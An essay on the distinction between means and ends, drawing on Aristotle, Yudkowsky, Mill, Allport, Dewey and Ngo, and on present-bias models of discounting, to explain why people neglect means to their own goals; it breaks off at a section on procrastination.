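# Means and Ends: Why People Neglect What Serves Their Own Goals, and How Goals Can Be Made to Last

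## What makes something a means or an end

An *end*, or terminal value, is something a person wants for its own sake. A *means*, or instrumental value, is something she wants because it makes an end more likely or greater. Someone who swallows a bitter medicine, for example, usually wants it only because she wants to get well. The distinction goes back to ancient Greek philosophy, and modern theories of rational choice still depend on some version of it.

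The distinction between means and ends matters in practice because many useful means bring their benefits late. Exercise, savings and a good name require effort or sacrifice now and bring benefits over years, and people often seem to do less for them than their own ends would justify. Judging whether they do requires knowing how much an end would justify.

### Where the chain stops

In *Nicomachean Ethics, Book I*, Aristotle arranged human pursuits in chains. Craftsmen make bridles for riding, soldiers ride to serve the general's strategy, and the general plans for victory. Each later end ranks above the earlier one because people pursue the earlier for the sake of the later.

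Aristotle thought that a chain of means and ends has to stop somewhere. If people chose everything for the sake of something else, the process would go on to infinity and desire would be "empty and vain". Someone who wants bridles only for riding, and riding only for war, has no reason to want any of them unless she wants something further along the chain for its own sake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002, revised June 2025) reaches the same conclusion by asking why it is good to help people in need. One answer is that it is good that they get what they need, and that may be good because it pleases them. Eventually the only answer left is that something is good in itself.

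Aristotle also graded ends by how final they are. People choose wealth and flutes only for the sake of something else. They choose honour, pleasure and virtue for themselves, and would do so even if nothing came of them, but they also choose them for the sake of happiness. They choose happiness only for itself. So the same thing can be both an end and a means, as health probably is for most people.

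The argument about infinity does not show that all chains of wanting stop at the same place, even if each one stops somewhere, just as everyone has a mother but not everyone has the same mother. Several commentators have accused Aristotle of this mistake. Vranas (2005), in *Aristotle on the Best Good*, defends him by reading the passage as assuming both that there is some end for which people pursue everything else and that they pursue at least one thing for its own sake alone. Together these assumptions imply a single highest end. Since people pursue everything else for the sake of the universal end, that end is the only thing they can pursue for its own sake alone.

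Vranas finds a subtler gap, which is that a chain can be finite and still never stop if it runs in a circle. Someone might work in order to eat, eat to keep up her strength, and keep up her strength in order to work. To Coren (2018), in *Making Sense of the Sentence*, the claim that desire would then be empty looks false as it stands but plausible as a remark about ordinary human lives. *The Argument for a Final End in Nicomachean Ethics 1. 1-2* reads the passage as advice that rational people do better to organise their lives around a final end, whether or not they must have one. For the distinction between means and ends, it is enough that most people want a few things for their own sake, though some philosophers doubt even that.

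### What a means is worth

Ordinary English blurs the distinction, since people use the same verb when they want to save a sister's life and when they want to give her penicillin. For that reason the writer on rationality Eliezer Yudkowsky turned to a small piece of decision theory. The model in Yudkowsky (2007), *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values*, has four parts. Applied to a man whose sister has pneumonia, they are:

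- the possible *outcomes*: she lives, or she dies;
- the available *actions*: give her penicillin, or withhold it;
- a *utility function*, which gives each outcome a number for how much he wants it: 1 if she lives, 0 if she dies;
- *conditional probabilities*, his beliefs about how likely each outcome is after each action: she survives with probability 0.9 if he gives the drug and 0.3 if he does not.

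The expected utility of an action is the sum, over all outcomes, of each outcome's utility times its probability given that action:

EU(action) = Σ U(outcome) × P(outcome | action)

Giving penicillin scores 1 × 0.9 + 0 × 0.1 = 0.9. Withholding it scores 1 × 0.3 + 0 × 0.7 = 0.3. He therefore gives the drug, and its value to him as a means is the difference, 0.6.

Suppose he now comes to believe that penicillin causes pneumonia and that going without it is the cure, so the two survival chances are swapped. Giving her the drug has an expected utility of 0.3 and withholding it 0.9, so the drug is worth −0.6, and he would try hard to keep it away from her. His utility function still assigns 1 to her survival and 0 to her death. Only his beliefs have changed, and this has reversed the value of the means but not the value of the end.

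The same arithmetic applies to earlier steps in a chain of means. Suppose he has no penicillin in the house, and a drive to the pharmacy gives him a 0.8 chance of getting some. If he drives, his sister's chance of survival is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.78. If he stays at home, it is 0.3. The drive is worth the difference, 0.48, which is 0.8 times the drug's value of 0.6. If he reverses his belief about penicillin, the drive's value drops to −0.48, although he has learned nothing new about roads or pharmacies. Adding the 0.48 to the 0.6 would be a mistake, because both figures measure the same good, the sister's improved chance of living.

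Yudkowsky illustrates instrumental value with a trip to buy chocolate. A person gets her keys so that she can use the car, and uses the car to drive to the shop. If the radio reports that an earthquake has destroyed the shop's chocolate, she no longer has a reason to take any of these steps. On this account, instrumental value is a shortcut in planning. A person notices that one state of affairs usually leads to another she wants, and aims at the first without recalculating each time. The shortcut can fail, for example when someone gets into a car by ripping off the door with a steam shovel, even though getting into a car is normally a good step towards driving it.

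An end need not outweigh everything else, though this is often misunderstood. If saving the sister would somehow destroy the Earth, her brother would not save her, but her life could still be an end for him. The outcome in which she recovers and the Earth perishes contains two things he cares about, one of them terrible, and a full utility function scores the whole outcome. It is also a common mistake to argue that people only ever want their own satisfaction because they always choose the action they favour most. This confuses the value of an action with the value of an outcome. A mother who dies pushing her son out of the path of a truck favoured that action because of an outcome in which he lives, and that outcome need not include her own state of mind.

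### Ends and intrinsic value

Many writers use "intrinsic value" as the opposite of "instrumental value". *Two distinctions in goodness* (Korsgaard, 1996; first published in 1983) argues that this confuses two distinctions. The first is between valuing a thing as an end and valuing it as a means. The second is between intrinsic value, which a thing has because of its own nature, and extrinsic value, which it gets from its relations to something else. A person may therefore value something as an end even though its value is extrinsic.

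In *A Distinction in Value* (1999), Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen give the example of a dress that belonged to Princess Diana. An admirer may treasure the dress for its own sake, yet she does so because Diana owned it, which is a fact about its history and not about its cloth or cut. She would not care about a perfect copy. A sceptic could say that the dress is really a means of feeling connected to Diana. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen reply that a wish for connection may well explain how the admirer came to treasure the dress, but that this doesn't mean she treasures it for its usefulness.

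They find Korsgaard's own argument less convincing. It places the source of an end's value in the interest people take in it, but "source" could mean either the features for which people value a thing or whatever makes those features count. A chess move is legal because of the position on the board, and the rules are what make that position matter. Similarly, human desire might give a thing value entirely for the sake of its internal features, and that value would still be intrinsic in the usual sense. This objection doesn't apply to the dress, because people value it for its relation to Diana.

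Langton (2007) points out in *Objective and Unconditioned Value* that penicillin could cure infections for thousands of years before anyone discovered that it could, so it had instrumental value even though nobody valued it as a means. What would serve a person's ends can therefore differ from what she believes would serve them, and she can hardly neglect a means she has never heard of.

The wider dispute is still open. Korsgaard (2025), in *Selections from The Natural History of the Good*, now holds that whatever is good is good for someone, so goodness is always a relation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on intrinsic value keeps that traditional term for whatever is valuable for its own sake, but states that this doesn't settle where such value comes from. The question of neglect concerns what a person wants as an end. The villain imagined in the same entry can neglect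 his health like anyone else, even though his good health, while good for him, is perhaps bad in itself because of his villainy.

### What an end asks of a person

Philosophers call adopting suitable means to one's ends "instrumental rationality." The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) counts anything that may help bring about an end as a means, even if it does not guarantee success. Flicking a switch causes a room to light up, playing one measure is part of playing a sonata, registering for a conference is a precondition of attending it, and vaccination prevents an illness that might have ruined the school year.

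Part of instrumental rationality concerns reasons. If a person has reason to pursue an end, she therefore has some reason to take the means to it. Philosophers say that reasons "transmit" from ends to means, but they disagree about how much of a reason's force transmits. Not all of it can transmit in every case. For example, someone who ought to take a job in Alaska has no duty to fly there if the ticket costs more than the job pays and she can go by ship for free. Similarly, a doctor seems to have no reason to add a second drug if the first will relieve the patient's pain anyway.

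A case from the philosophers Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter is closer to everyday life. Professor Procrastinate ought to review a certain book, and can do so only if he accepts the commission. But if he accepts, he will very probably never write the review. His colleague Professor Dispatch would write it promptly, and so has a better reason to accept. The expected-utility account handles these cases easily, because it values a means only for the difference it makes to the chance of the end, and then weighs that value against the means' drawbacks. The superfluous drug makes no difference to that chance, so it has no value as a means, while Procrastinate's acceptance makes a small difference and has a little. Some philosophers disagree about Procrastinate. They say that he ought to accept and then write the review, and that his predictable failure does not excuse him.

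The other part concerns coherence. Suppose a student intends to earn a degree, believes that she will earn it only if she now forms the intention to sit Friday's exam, and refuses to form that intention. By her own beliefs, her plan will fail. She could fix this at any time by intending to sit the exam, giving up on the degree, or changing her mind about whether the exam is necessary. Coherence alone does not require one of these over the others. If it required her to intend the means, then a ruler who intended to stay in power, and believed that only killing a rival would keep him there, would be obliged to plan the murder. Philosophers largely agree that the incoherent person breaks some requirement, but they dispute whether she has a reason to obey it. Jonathan Way points to the mental effort wasted on an intention one is not pursuing, and Michael Bratman to the value of governing oneself.

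Strict incoherence of this kind is rare because its conditions are narrow. The person must believe that the means is necessary, not just one good way among several, and that she has to intend it now. A new doctoral student who does not yet intend to file her final paperwork is coherent if she trusts herself to do it when the time comes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits the philosopher Joseph Raz with observing that there may be very few opportunities for real incoherence.

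The means that people are said to neglect almost never meet those conditions. No single run is necessary for good health at seventy, and no single deposit is necessary for a comfortable retirement. A person can skip today's run, sincerely intend to go tomorrow, and be coherent on each of a thousand days, yet get steadily less fit because she runs too little overall.

### Neglect and its signs

*Neglect of a means* is when a person does less for a means than makes sense given her own ends, her beliefs and what she would have to give up. If it makes sense for her to exercise four hours a week and she does three, she neglects exercise by an hour. Doing more than makes sense by the same standard is *over-pursuit*.

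Whether someone is neglecting a means depends on their own goals. A smoker who cares little about a long life may be making no mistake about means, even if a doctor disagrees with his priorities. A smoker who wants health above everything but lights up out of habit does neglect it, even though his intention to strike a match is consistent with his intention to smoke. Someone who has never heard that exercise protects the heart lacks information, unlike someone who knows it and still doesn't exercise. The time and effort a means takes also matter. A nurse on double shifts who never gets to the gym may be doing as much for her health as makes sense in her circumstances.

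This makes neglect hard to see from outside. Beshears, Choi and colleagues observe that economists nearly always assume the preferences they infer from people's choices are those people's true interests. On that assumption, someone who saves little must want little in old age, so her low saving can't count as neglect. To find neglect, one needs evidence that a person's choices don't serve her own ends.

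A person may care less about later benefits without being inconsistent. *Time Discounting and Time Preference* (Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue, 2002) defines intertemporal choices as decisions that trade off costs and benefits occurring at different times. The standard economic model of such choices uses a *discount factor*, δ, which is the weight, between 0 and 1, that a benefit keeps for each period of delay. With δ = 0.9 a year, a benefit worth 100 today is worth 90 if it comes in one year, 81 in two and about 35 in ten. Someone with a low δ will do little for distant benefits, but that alone is not neglect, because the low weight is part of what she wants.

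If the yearly discount factor δ is constant, adding the same wait to two future rewards shrinks the value of both in the same proportion, so it cannot change which one a person prefers. A *preference reversal* is therefore a sign of neglect. For example, a person may prefer a larger, later benefit from a month away, but take a smaller, sooner one when it is at hand. If she has learned nothing new in between and her costs are what she expected, at least one of the two choices does not fit her ends. But a cold, a hard week at work or random error can also make someone skip a planned run, so a reversal alone does not prove neglect.

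People also reveal that they are neglecting their own goals when they wrongly predict their own behaviour. Someone who expects to go to the gym twice a week but goes twice a month has shown how much exercise she thought worth doing and how far she fell short of it. In *Now or Later?*, Crawford (2014) describes how behavioural economists explain procrastination by saying that people give extra weight to the present and may be naive about what their future selves will choose. A wrong prediction can have other causes, such as underestimating how long the drive takes, so it is the strongest evidence of neglect when the person keeps making it after she has had every chance to learn.

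People's willingness to pay to limit their own future choices is harder to explain away, because a person who trusts her later choices has no reason to want fewer options, let alone pay to lose some. Laibson's *Golden Eggs and Hyperbolic Discounting* shows that people whose preferences shift over time have a motive to constrain their future choices, for example by holding savings in an asset they cannot sell immediately.

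The absence of such a wish shows much less. Dean (2022), in *Temptation and Self Control*, expects the wish only from people who feel temptation, foresee it, and are certain about the future. Anyone unsure about the future has a good reason to keep her options open, and Ericson and Laibson (2018), in *Intertemporal Choice*, note that people can favour the present without wanting commitment. People who mispredict their own behaviour also tend not to have the wish, because someone who is wrongly sure she will go to the gym on Tuesday sees no reason to pay anyone to make her go.

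## Whether the line between means and ends is real

Suppose a woman takes up running because her doctor is worried about her blood pressure. She hates it at first, but two years later she loves it and plans her holidays around it. Running was a means to health when she started. Philosophers and psychologists disagree about what it is now, and some doubt that there is a clear answer. The question matters because we need to know a person's ends to judge whether she is neglecting a means to them, and her ends are harder to know if pursuing a means can give her new ones.

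### Means as shortcuts

One view is that ends are fixed inputs to a decision, and means are a convenience in working the decision out. In the simplest version of Yudkowsky's model, each action leads straight to an outcome, so there are no means. *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* explains that means return once the model includes the chain of causes between action and outcome. The woman who wants lower blood pressure, for example, can aim at fitness, because almost any way of getting fit lowers blood pressure. Yudkowsky calls such a shortcut a "leaky abstraction", a programmer's term for a simplification that works until some detail it leaves out starts to matter. If she develops a heart condition that makes hard running dangerous, she should set aside the rule that fitness is good for her and work out the consequences again.

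On this view she never needs to want running for its own sake. Yudkowsky argues that a creature whose only end is leaving descendants would still eat, because starving creatures leave no descendants. He says people often mistakenly think it would starve unless it also valued food as an end. Drivers, similarly, open car doors without valuing open doors as an end.

A means also comes with limits that an end lacks. In *Instrumental Goals Are a Different and Friendlier Kind of Thing than Terminal Goals*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) imagine someone whose only end is to bake a chocolate cake. She doesn't mind if the oven melts ten minutes after the cake is done. But she wants cocoa powder only as far as it helps with the cake, so she has reason not to wreck the oven while fetching the cocoa. Similarly, a woman who runs only for her health has a reason to stop before she ruins her knees.

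Her love of running is harder to fit into the model. Perhaps enjoyment was always one of her ends, and she has discovered that running provides it. Or perhaps her ends have changed, which the model allows but cannot explain, since it takes ends as given.

Working out whether running has become an end is also harder than it looks. Suppose a year of running is worth 10 to her for its effect on her health, and the time and discomfort subtract 6. While she wants it only as a means, it is worth 4 on balance. If swimming did as much for her health but its time and discomfort subtracted only 5, it would be worth 5, and she ought to switch. But if she comes to value running itself at 5, running is worth 10 + 5 − 6 = 9, and she should keep at it.

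If running did nothing for her health, it would be worth 5 − 6 = −1 and she would stop, even though running is partly an end for her. So whether she would stop is a poor test of whether running is an end. A better test is whether she would swap running for something equally healthy and no more trouble. Even then, she might refuse only because her friends are at the running club.

Yudkowsky admits that people have no easy way to tell whether they value something as a means or an end. A programming language can keep two types of value apart, but the human brain apparently doesn't separate means from ends this way. "We should ban guns" and "We should save lives" don't feel like different kinds of belief, although the first usually depends on a prediction about crime. People probably don't remember how they came to value most things. They can test themselves with dilemmas to find out where a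 value comes from, but Yudkowsky thinks this is error-prone.

So the sharp line between means and ends describes an ideal decision-maker better than it describes a person. The line can still be real even if it is hard to see. But if people don't keep track of why they want something, they could easily go on wanting it after the original reason has gone.

### Means that become ends

In *Utilitarianism* (1863), Mill argued that means often become ends. He held that happiness is the only thing desirable as an end, so he had to explain why people also want virtue and money for their own sake. His answer was that happiness has parts. Enjoying music or health is part of being happy, rather than a means to some further thing called happiness. Other things start as means to happiness and later become parts of it.

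Mill's clearest example is money. Originally it is no more desirable than a heap of glittering pebbles, and people want it for what it buys. Some then come to want the money itself because they associate it with everything it buys. Mill points out that the desire to possess money is often stronger than the desire to use it, and can keep growing as the desires money would satisfy fade. If a miser wanted money only as a means, he should want less of it as he wanted fewer things.

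Mill would therefore say that health was part of the runner's happiness from the start and that running has since become another part. But he also thought that people can keep doing something from habit after they have stopped wanting it, sometimes even when they would prefer, on reflection, not to. A woman who puts on her running shoes at six every morning might love running or might just be used to it, and an observer couldn't tell which from watching her.

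In *Hedonism*, a chapter of *Principia Ethica* (1903), the philosopher G. E. Moore attacked Mill's argument. Mill had defined happiness as pleasure and the absence of pain. Moore objected that coins are not feelings, so they cannot be part of anyone's pleasure. Mill's doctrine depends on separating the one thing that is good as an end from everything that is good only as a means, but here he treats a means to happiness as part of it. Moore also accused Mill of confusing what people desire with what is desirable.

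This is a strong objection to the claim that happiness is the only end. Mill could reply that the pleasant part is the miser's awareness of his money, but then the coins are a means again. The objection is much weaker against Mill's psychology, because Moore does not dispute that some people want money for its own sake, or that they first wanted it for what it could buy.

Allport (1937), in *The Functional Autonomy of Motives*, built a theory of personality on this kind of change. Many psychologists of the time, including Sigmund Freud and William McDougall, traced every adult motive back to a few drives that all people share. On this view, a concert pianist's devotion to music might really be a form of self-assertion. Allport thought that adult motives grow out of earlier ones but stop depending on them, as a tree keeps growing after its seed has stopped feeding it. He called this *functional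 autonomy*.

He began with everyday cases. A sailor goes to sea to earn a living, becomes a rich banker, and still longs for the sea. A musician starts practising because someone insulted his playing, and keeps practising long after anyone would dare insult it. A good workman cannot bring himself to do a sloppy job, even when careful work costs him money. A student takes a course because it meets at a convenient hour and becomes absorbed in the subject for life. A young mother looks after an unwanted baby because she fears the neighbours and the law, comes to love the child, and later stands by him when he has become a criminal and a disgrace to her.

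Allport then listed nine kinds of evidence, many of them from experiments. Among them:

- People whom an experimenter interrupted in a task remembered it better than tasks they had finished, and went back to it even in the face of considerable opposition.
- Rats that had learned a habit only because they were hungry often kept performing it when they were full.
- Rats with experience of a long, difficult path to a goal went on using it for a time after they had learned a short, easy one.
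- An irritant on rats' ears made them scratch. A month after the experiment began, the ears looked healthy under a microscope, but the rats were still making a very large number of cleaning movements.
- Factory workers who sped up for a special incentive kept up the faster pace after the incentive ended.
- People tend to be interested in what they are good at.

This evidence shows more clearly that behaviour outlasts its original cause than that people come to want the behaviour for itself. A rat that scratches a healthy ear has a habit, but nothing suggests that scratching has become one of its ends. Allport also cites nervous tics and phobias, but most sufferers would gladly lose them. Interest could also lead to ability rather than result from it, since people probably get good at things they already like. The everyday cases are more relevant, because the banker misses the sea and the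 student is unhappy without his subject. But they are only illustrations, and Allport doesn't say how often such changes happen.

McDougall had raised a good objection to an earlier version of the idea by the psychologist Robert Woodworth. If practising a skill could turn it into a motive, the skills people have practised most should motivate them most, yet hardly anyone gets dressed for the sake of getting dressed. Allport conceded the point and changed the theory so that only a skill a person is still mastering is motivating in itself. A small child learning to dress does it for its own sake, and so does someone learning to drive, but both lose interest once they can do it without thinking. Interests such as art, science and love can last for life because nobody perfects them.

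If this is right, some means to health are much more likely than others to become ends. A runner can always try to run farther or faster. Flossing offers little to improve after the first week, and swallowing a pill offers nothing. Allport acknowledged in a footnote that his rule has exceptions, since some adults love walking or talking for its own sake.

None of this contradicts a sharp line between means and ends at a single moment. On any given morning, the runner may want to run partly for its own sake and partly for her health. Mill and Allport add that ends are not fixed. How much she wants to run for each reason changes over time, and the change often starts with doing the thing for some other reason.

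### Ends that depend on what they cost

The American philosopher John Dewey went further and denied that a person has a settled set of ends she can consult before she looks at the means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dewey's Moral Philosophy* sets out the argument, which he made most fully in *Theory of Valuation* (1939). For example, someone walking to a lake comes to a deep ditch. The only log that reaches across is narrow at one end, her balance is poor, and a fall would injure her badly. She may decide that the lake is less attractive than she thought. If there is a hungry-looking bear on the far side, she will like the idea even less. Dewey concluded that it is irrational to settle on an end before finding out what the means involve and what reaching the end will lead to.

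Someone who thinks the line is sharp can easily reply that the walker wants to reach the lake as much as ever but wants even more to avoid a broken leg, so her utility function hasn't changed.

Another of Dewey's examples is harder to handle this way. A man shopping for a suit has always cared more about price and durability than about style. This suit, however, is for job interviews, and the job would pay far more than he earns now. His old priorities don't settle how much style should count this time, because he formed them for a different life. Dewey thought people work out such weights while deliberating over the actual options. The runner may be in the same position. Before she started, she probably had no exact view of how many Sunday mornings her health was worth, and she formed one by giving some up.

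The usual objection is that this leads to the infinite regress Aristotle warned of. Dewey accepted that at any given time a person simply values some things and judges the rest by them. But the person can question those things at another time, so none of them is a permanent stopping point.

In *Human Nature and Conduct* (1922), Dewey also reversed the usual order of means and ends. He argued that people first throw and shoot on impulse, find that they like it, and then set up targets to make it more interesting. A runner who enters a ten-kilometre race does much the same. The finishing line is useful to her only because it gives her training structure, and when she crosses it she will probably pick another race. Dewey thought that treating any end as complete in itself, even health, makes people narrow and in extreme cases fanatical, because they stop noticing the other effects of their actions.

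The claim that ends are really means depends partly on an ambiguity in the word "end." In a reply to Leon Trotsky, reprinted in 1964, Dewey distinguished health as an actual result from a man's idea of the health he hopes to attain. The idea guides what he does, so it is a means. But the man wants to be healthy, and a useful idea of health would not satisfy him. Many means also leave no trace in the end they serve. For example, a patient who recovers after taking a bitter medicine has no reason to value the bitterness.

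Dewey's view makes neglect hard to detect. McDonald, in *Dewey's Theory of Values*, quotes him as saying that how much a person values an end is measured by the care she gives to the means, not by what she says about how precious it is. By that measure, someone who talks about health but never exercises does not value health much, and so can hardly be neglecting it. Dewey also thought that a wish becomes an end only when a person works out how to achieve it with the means she has, so someone who longs to be fit but has never looked into how does not yet have fitness as an end.

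This probably explains some apparent neglect, but not all of it. A person who has planned a route, bought shoes and set an alarm has a real aim even by Dewey's standard, and she can still stay in bed. Dewey knew that people often do what they are used to instead of what they intended, and he attributed this to people setting aims without enough regard for present conditions, including their own habits.

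### Goals built on other goals

The AI researcher Richard Ngo doubts the line for another reason, which he explains with an analogy. Suppose we sorted an organism's genes into "instrumental" genes, which help it to reproduce, and "terminal" genes, which it passes on for their own sake. The genes for chlorophyll in plants would look terminal, because they hardly ever change and other genes evolve in ways that help to pass them on. Someone who treated them as the plant's purpose would even make correct predictions. Yet these genes persist because they came early, later genes evolved to work with them, and replacing them now would break too much, not because they are passed on for their own sake.

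Ngo thinks human goals develop in much the same way. A child starts with a few goals and finds strategies for achieving them. Those strategies become goals themselves, which then need their own strategies. On this account, an end is just a goal that is harder to replace than others and has more influence over them. The runner took up running for her health. Since then she has chosen her friends, her diet and perhaps her flat to fit in with running, and giving it up would now disrupt all of these.

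Ngo argues that people who sharply separate means from ends tend to divide life into a phase of gathering resources and a later phase of spending them on what they really want, a picture he associates with the philosopher Nick Bostrom. If goals develop as Ngo describes, people also form many of their eventual goals during the gathering phase. He suggests looking for compromises that let a person's goals support each other, instead of deciding which of them are the true ends.

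Perhaps the best reply is that only means depend on beliefs, as with the penicillin, so only a means can rest on a factual mistake. Someone who eats spinach for her health is mistaken if spinach isn't healthy. Liking the taste of chocolate doesn't require any such belief, so it can't be false, though it can conflict with her other goals. This is true regardless of which goal came first or how much depends on it. If the runner discovered that running does nothing for her blood pressure, she would lose one reason to run but keep the other. The reply allows for mixed cases, since her love of running may depend partly on a flattering belief about how fast she is.

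Another reply to the account is that building on a goal is neither necessary nor sufficient for making it an end. Many people do a job for decades and arrange their whole lives around it without ever coming to love it, and many love something the first time they try it, before they have built anything on it. This is a problem for Allport too, if anyone takes his examples to show what usually happens.

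Critics also worry that new goals dilute the old ones. A small charity might hire staff to help with its mission and grow into a large organisation that cares about profit, publicity and bonuses. If the founders could have prevented this without any downside, they presumably should have. Ngo replies that a new goal need not harm existing goals, just as a new employee need not harm existing colleagues. The critics accept that a new goal can be worth having when the work can't be done otherwise, but they see no gain in adding one if a person could pursue the original goal directly.

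Dilution is a practical danger for the runner. While she ran only for her health, a damaged knee was a clear reason to stop. Now that she loves running, she may run on the bad knee and end up less healthy than if she had never started. Allport describes a similar case, a businessman who has long been secure but works himself into ill health for the sake of his plans. If the runner's goal is health, running on the bad knee is over-pursuit. But if running is now one of her ends, she may be willing to accept some loss of health for it.

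One proposal in response to Ngo is to speak of *managed* and *unmanaged* goals instead of means and ends. A goal is managed if a person's other goals can limit, change or cancel it, and unmanaged if nothing else in the person's mind can overrule it. For example, someone who wants caffeine might set out to get coffee, but if the coffee machine is broken and she settles for tea, she should stop looking for coffee. Most goals would fall somewhere between fully managed and fully unmanaged, perhaps in two loose clusters. Managing a goal tightly tends to rule out many good options along with a few bad ones. The suggested alternative is to adopt goals that fit well with the others from the start, so that they need little control.

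The new terms describe a change in the runner. In her first month she would have switched to swimming if her doctor had told her to, and now she would argue. But they don't replace the old distinction, which is about why a person has a goal, not whether other goals can overrule it. A father may love fishing for its own sake and still drop it when his child is ill, so his goal is both managed and an end. An alcoholic's other goals may fail to overrule his craving, but this doesn't show that he values drinking as an end.

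Dewey's doubt about the line seems more serious than Ngo's, because people often work out what they want by finding out what they would have to give up to get it. But neither he nor Ngo shows that there is no difference between wanting something because of a belief about its results and wanting it without such a belief. A person can want the same thing in both ways at once, in proportions that she may not know and that change over the years.

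### Losing ends by neglecting means

If people acquire some of their ends by pursuing means, someone who neglects a means can lose more than the benefit she had in mind. A woman who never takes up running misses out on better health and perhaps on years of loving to run. She won't notice the second loss, because she has never loved running. Mill wrote that life would be "a poor thing" if people could enjoy only what they wanted to begin with. He believed that acquired pleasures are worth more than the original ones because they last longer and fill more of a person's life.

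This can change what makes sense for someone who is undecided. Suppose the runner's neighbour would get the same health benefit from a year of running, worth 10, but has less free time, so the burden of running would be 12 for him. On those figures, he is right not to run. But if there is a 60 percent chance that he would come to love running, and this would be worth 5 to him, that chance raises the expected benefit by 3, to 13, which is 1 more than the burden.

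The extra 3 counts only if he cares now about enjoying himself later, as most people do, and believes he might come to love running. If that possibility has never occurred to him, staying at home is reasonable given his ends, his beliefs and the drawbacks of running. He isn't neglecting anything, but he misses out on something he would have been glad to have.

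## The view that people overweight the present

The most influential explanation of neglect is that people give too much weight to whatever is happening now. O'Donoghue and Rabin, in *Doing It Now or Later* (1999), illustrate this with an unpleasant job that takes seven hours on 1 April or eight hours on 15 April. Asked on 1 February, virtually everyone would choose 1 April. But when that day comes, most people are apt to put the job off until 15 April, even though they have learned nothing new about it.

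Most ways of improving health also require effort before they bring any benefit. Someone with a *present bias* gives full weight to today's effort but less to the later benefit, so she does less than she planned. This can happen even if she cares a great deal about her health, knows what running does for it and has time to run. The explanation is attractive partly because it doesn't assume she is mistaken about the facts or has unusual goals.

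### Plans that come undone

In 1955 the economist Robert Strotz asked when a person who has made the best plan for her future will still want to follow it later. She will if she discounts the future at a constant rate. Otherwise she may want to change the plan merely because time has passed. Strotz also distinguished people who foresee such changes of mind from people who don't. But as O'Donoghue and Rabin point out in *Present Bias* (2015), he formally analysed only those who foresee them, and he did not concentrate on people who favour the present.

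Psychologists supplied a specific pattern of discounting. Their work with animals in the 1960s and 1970s suggested that a reward loses value quickly over the first short delay and then more and more slowly. Ainslie (1975), in *Specious Reward*, built a theory of human impulsiveness on this pattern, which psychologists call *hyperbolic discounting*. The usual formula is

V = A / (1 + kD)

where V is the value of the reward now, A is its size, D is the delay, and k measures how steeply the person discounts.

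Suppose k is 0.2 per day, and someone has to choose between a reward of 60 and a reward of 100 that comes five days after it. Her preference depends on how far away the smaller reward is:

| Days until the smaller reward | Value of the 60 | Value of the 100, five days later |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 | 25 |
| 2.5 | 40 | 40 |
| 0 | 60 | 50 |

Ten days ahead, she prefers to wait for the 100. Two and a half days ahead, she is indifferent, and when the 60 is available, she takes it. This preference reversal happens because the smaller reward triples in value over those ten days, from 20 to 60, while the larger one only doubles.

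Discounting at a constant rate, however steep, cannot cause a reversal. Suppose another person is so impatient that rewards lose half their value to her with every five days of delay. When the 60 is at hand, she also values the 100 at 50, so she takes the 60. Ten days earlier, the two rewards were worth 15 and 12.5 to her, so she was already planning to take the 60.

Ainslie's account explains how a person can sincerely resolve to do something and then break the resolution. Her preference for the smaller reward is temporary, beginning after she makes the resolution and ending when the temptation has passed.

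### An extra weight on now

In the 1990s the economist David Laibson took up a simpler formula, which Edmund Phelps and Robert Pollak had published in 1968, and used it to study how people save. It keeps the ordinary discount factor δ and adds a second number, β, which reduces the value of everything that isn't immediate. If a person will experience benefits u₀ now, u₁ in the next period, u₂ in the one after and so on, she values them today at

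U = u₀ + β(δu₁ + δ²u₂ + δ³u₃ + …)

If β is 1, this is ordinary discounting, but if β is below 1, she has a present bias. Economists call this the β-δ model, or *quasi-hyperbolic discounting* because it approximates Ainslie's hyperbolic curve. Laibson's work made present bias a mainstream topic in economics.

For example, a woman with β = 0.75 and δ = 1 is impatient only because of her bias towards the present. The effort of a run lowers her utility by 7 at the time, and the health benefit raises it by 8 later.

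- When she plans to run tomorrow, the run is worth 0.75 × (8 − 7) = +0.75.
- When the day comes, it is worth 0.75 × 8 − 7 = −1.

So every evening she intends to run the next day, and every day she stays at home.

Because of her bias, a later benefit of 8 feels like 6 on the day, so she neglects worthwhile runs that take an effort between 6 and 8. She still goes for an easy run that takes an effort of 5, and she rightly doesn't plan one that takes 9. If this model is right, people manage the easy means to their goals and neglect those that are worthwhile but demanding.

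One might object that this isn't neglect, because on the day itself she prefers to stay at home, and it seems arbitrary to treat what she wanted the evening before as what she really wants. O'Donoghue and Rabin judge her choices by her long-run view, which means setting β to 1. Another reply treats every day alike. Suppose she could choose, once and for all, between running every day from today and never running. Today's run would still be worth −1 to her, but each later run would be worth +0.75, so with two or more later runs she would choose to run. She would make the same choice on almost any other day. So by her own standards on nearly every day of her life, never running is the worse option.

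*Present Bias* also argues that ordinary discounting can't explain even mild impatience from one day to the next. A man who cared 1 percent more about today than about tomorrow, and who discounted at a constant rate, would care roughly forty times as much about today as about the same day next year, since 0.99³⁶⁵ is about 0.026. Nobody does. If he cared only 0.1 percent more about today, the yearly figure would be 0.69, which sounds more reasonable. But he would also care only 0.69 times as much about the eighth year from now as about the seventh, and O'Donoghue and Rabin don't think people are like that. A β slightly below 1 allows him to be impatient today without being indifferent to the distant future.

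The hyperbola and the β-δ model predict that people change their minds at different times. On the hyperbola in the table, a person switches two and a half days before the smaller reward arrives, whereas in the β-δ model she switches only when she can have it at once. O'Donoghue and Rabin favour the β-δ model, although they admit that few studies compare the two directly. Some experimenters have postponed all the rewards on offer, so that none is immediate, and found little departure from constant discounting, which fits the β-δ model better than the hyperbola.

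Ainslie disagrees, arguing in *"Eyes Open" Self Control* that people sometimes resist a temptation while giving it their full attention, which the β-δ model has difficulty predicting and the pure hyperbola predicts in detail. He accepts that returning to the hyperbola has a drawback, because a person's past incentives can no longer be used to make a unique prediction of her choice. Either curve is enough to explain why someone plans a run and then skips it.

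### Putting off a check-up

People also put off tasks that they need to do only once, and here it matters a great deal whether they foresee their own bias. *Naive* agents believe that they will act without bias from tomorrow on, while *sophisticated* agents know that they will be as biased tomorrow as they are today. Earlier economists had usually assumed that agents were one or the other, but O'Donoghue and Rabin compared the two systematically.

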